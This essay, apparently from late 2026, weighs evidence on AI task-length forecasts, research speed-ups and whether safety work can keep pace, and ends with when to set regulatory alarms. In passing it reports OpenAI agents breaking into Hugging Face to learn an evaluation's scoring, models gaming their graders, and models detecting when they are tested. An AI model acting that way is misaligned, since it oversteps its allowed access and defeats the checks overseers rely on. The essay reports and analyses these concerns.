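The original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by more than a factor of 100, on Naam's figures.

Critics of METR's graph had long expected some gap between its results and real work. Epoch AI asked in May 2025 why people still wrote their own emails if AI could do most tasks that take an hour. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every METR task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. METR's measurements are also imprecise for the best models. Its estimate of 12 hours for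 Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

Part of Naam's gap may come from comparing task times for different kinds of workers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or a contractor who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee may finish it much faster, by up to ten times in Naam's estimate. If OpenAI and Google estimated times for their own experienced staff, the gaps could shrink from 33 and 41 to as little as 3.3 and 4.1. METR also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, so a large gap for one kind doesn't contradict its benchmark.

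A constant gap would also delay the forecasts less than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months. Naam recognises this, so his more important claim is that real task lengths are growing more slowly than benchmarks predict and that the gap is widening.

OpenAI's published success rates support this claim at one level of reliability and contradict it at another. From March to October, success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task gets twice as long. In March the odds were 0.30 for the shorter tasks and 0.15 for the longer ones, so a doubling in length halved them. In October they were 0.85 and 0.54, a fall of only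 37%. Extending both curves to shorter tasks gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% reliability, real task lengths have been growing almost as fast as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for the benchmark, but at 80% they have hardly grown. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% row is rough because it extrapolates from two data points per month well beyond the range they cover, and its match with Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI is partly luck. Still, the choice of row greatly changes a forecast, since the horizon would take about two years to grow from 16 minutes to a full working day at the faster rate and nearly eight years at the slower one.

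The success rate that matters depends on how researchers work with agents. Marcus calls 50% a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and points out that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. An agent that works unattended for weeks needs that kind of reliability because its mistakes accumulate, but a researcher who checks every result can use a less reliable one. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and giving it to an agent and checking the answer takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, the researcher finishes such tasks about 1.1 times as fast on average, including the time spent redoing failures. At 46%, the researcher is about 1.5 times as fast. Agents can therefore speed up research considerably while failing more than half the time, but they can't yet take it over.

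Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run them. The failures therefore aren't concentrated in the work that requires taste. AI does best on coding benchmarks, so the low score for this kind of code is good evidence that clean test problems overstate its ability. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, so 20 minutes may be too low an estimate for checking.

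OpenAI warns that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. The rise in success overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned what agents are good at and chose tasks accordingly, but understates it if they grew more confident and delegated harder work. A company could separate model improvement from changes in task choice by giving old and new models the same sample of past tasks.

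In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to argue against people who extrapolate METR's trend to very short timelines. The argument is strong against anyone whose date for automated research comes directly from a time-horizon graph. It is weaker against METR's findings about Anthropic, which do not depend on time horizons, although Anthropic's capability index also consists of benchmarks.

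### Whether safety work can keep up

Suppose the next dangerous capability and the safety method it requires would each take two years of research without AI's help. If AI makes capabilities research twice as fast and safety research 1.3 times as fast, the capability arrives after 12 months and the safety method after about 18.5. If AI speeds up both equally, they arrive together. People who accept every earlier claim can therefore still disagree about the danger.

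OpenAI offers the hopeful view that an automated researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. It has also moved people into safety and alignment. Staff time on this work rose by 77% between January and September, a larger absolute increase than in any other major research area, and grew fastest after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining. He also expects current methods of auditing models to work less well as models get better at detecting when someone is testing them. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

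At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano argued that companies reward models for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading, Forbes Australia reported. If that is right, AI help with safety research is hard to trust, because a model could produce work that satisfies its graders without solving the problem. The Hugging Face attack fits this account, since the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but spoke in a personal capacity, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

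Kokotajlo's group expects the problem to get worse with each generation, as AI systems that do research build successors that drift further from what people intended. Narayanan is less worried because he expects people to remain necessary. He thinks more capable AI need not be less safe, as long as people can check the process at enough points and companies invest enough in understanding and controlling AI. His confidence about safety therefore depends partly on his doubts about the feedback loop.

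### Mowshowitz's complaint about late updates

Zvi Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly after METR's report and was surprised that others changed theirs so much. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that AI was speeding up their research, and to him, many of the November revisions "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously".

The complaint is fair when applied to people who already believed the companies, but others had good reason to wait for METR, because Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful. Suppose a reader thought it 50% likely that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research, and expected METR to report this 90% of the time if it was true and 20% of the time if it was false. METR's report should raise that reader's probability to 82%. But METR used Anthropic's own benchmark scores and worked closely with its staff. A second reader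 with the same starting belief might therefore expect METR to report a large acceleration 50% of the time even if there was none, and should end up at only 64%. Both readers reasoned correctly from the same report, but they trusted it to different degrees.

The alarmed forecasters also influence each other. Mother Jones describes them as a small world and notes that many premises of their arguments remain hotly contested. When several of them move their forecasts earlier after one report, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

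### Where to set the alarm

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same data and made the same forecast, because people want to act at different points.

| Who | When to act | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan | When AI development runs as a closed loop without people | Far off, in his view |
| Anthropic's policy | When AI doubles the pace of progress | Already reached, according to Cotra |
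| Pachocki | At limits on loss and other measures that companies agree in advance | Companies have not agreed on any |

Narayanan wants regulators to target full recursive self-improvement, which he considers more important and more practical to regulate than amounts of computing power or superintelligence itself. This target would produce few false alarms, because people would still be doing essential work until AI was close to the threshold. But once people's work is no longer essential, regulators may have little time left to act.

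A doubling of pace should come earlier, but it is hard to observe. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3x to 3x, so a company could argue for a long time about whether it had passed 2x. Pachocki's limits are easier to check because OpenAI can measure its models' loss, but it does not know which abilities will appear at the next level. He wants companies to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods for reading a model's written reasoning. Fortune reported that in September he also called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

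Some people would act even if AI progress didn't accelerate. Todd wrote in the spring that if existing trends merely continued, they would probably bring something like AGI and an intelligence explosion within three or four years. In his introduction to Naam's September essay, Noah Smith was agnostic about an explosion and doubted that the answer mattered much in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. Because they see a problem with or without acceleration, the dispute about METR's 1.9x is, for them, mostly about how urgent it is.

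Even a low probability of rapid take-off can justify precautions. Ege Erdil, who doubts that take-off will be rapid, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028. At that probability, a precaution that helps only if the explosion happens is worth taking if its benefit in that case would be more than five times as great as its drawbacks. Mowshowitz, who is less confident than the AI Futures Project about 2027, also wants more time, because he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well.

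Two people can also share a forecast but disagree about when to start work on safeguards. Suppose both expect AI to take over AI research in December 2027 and reach superintelligence in August 2028. One thinks companies and governments could put adequate safeguards in place within six months, so work could start when AI takes over AI research and still finish with two months to spare. The other thinks the safeguards would take 18 months, so work would have to start by February 2027. If it started only in December 2027, it would finish in June 2029, ten months too late. Trials of the safeguards could help resolve this disagreement by showing how long they take, but better measurements of AI progress would not.
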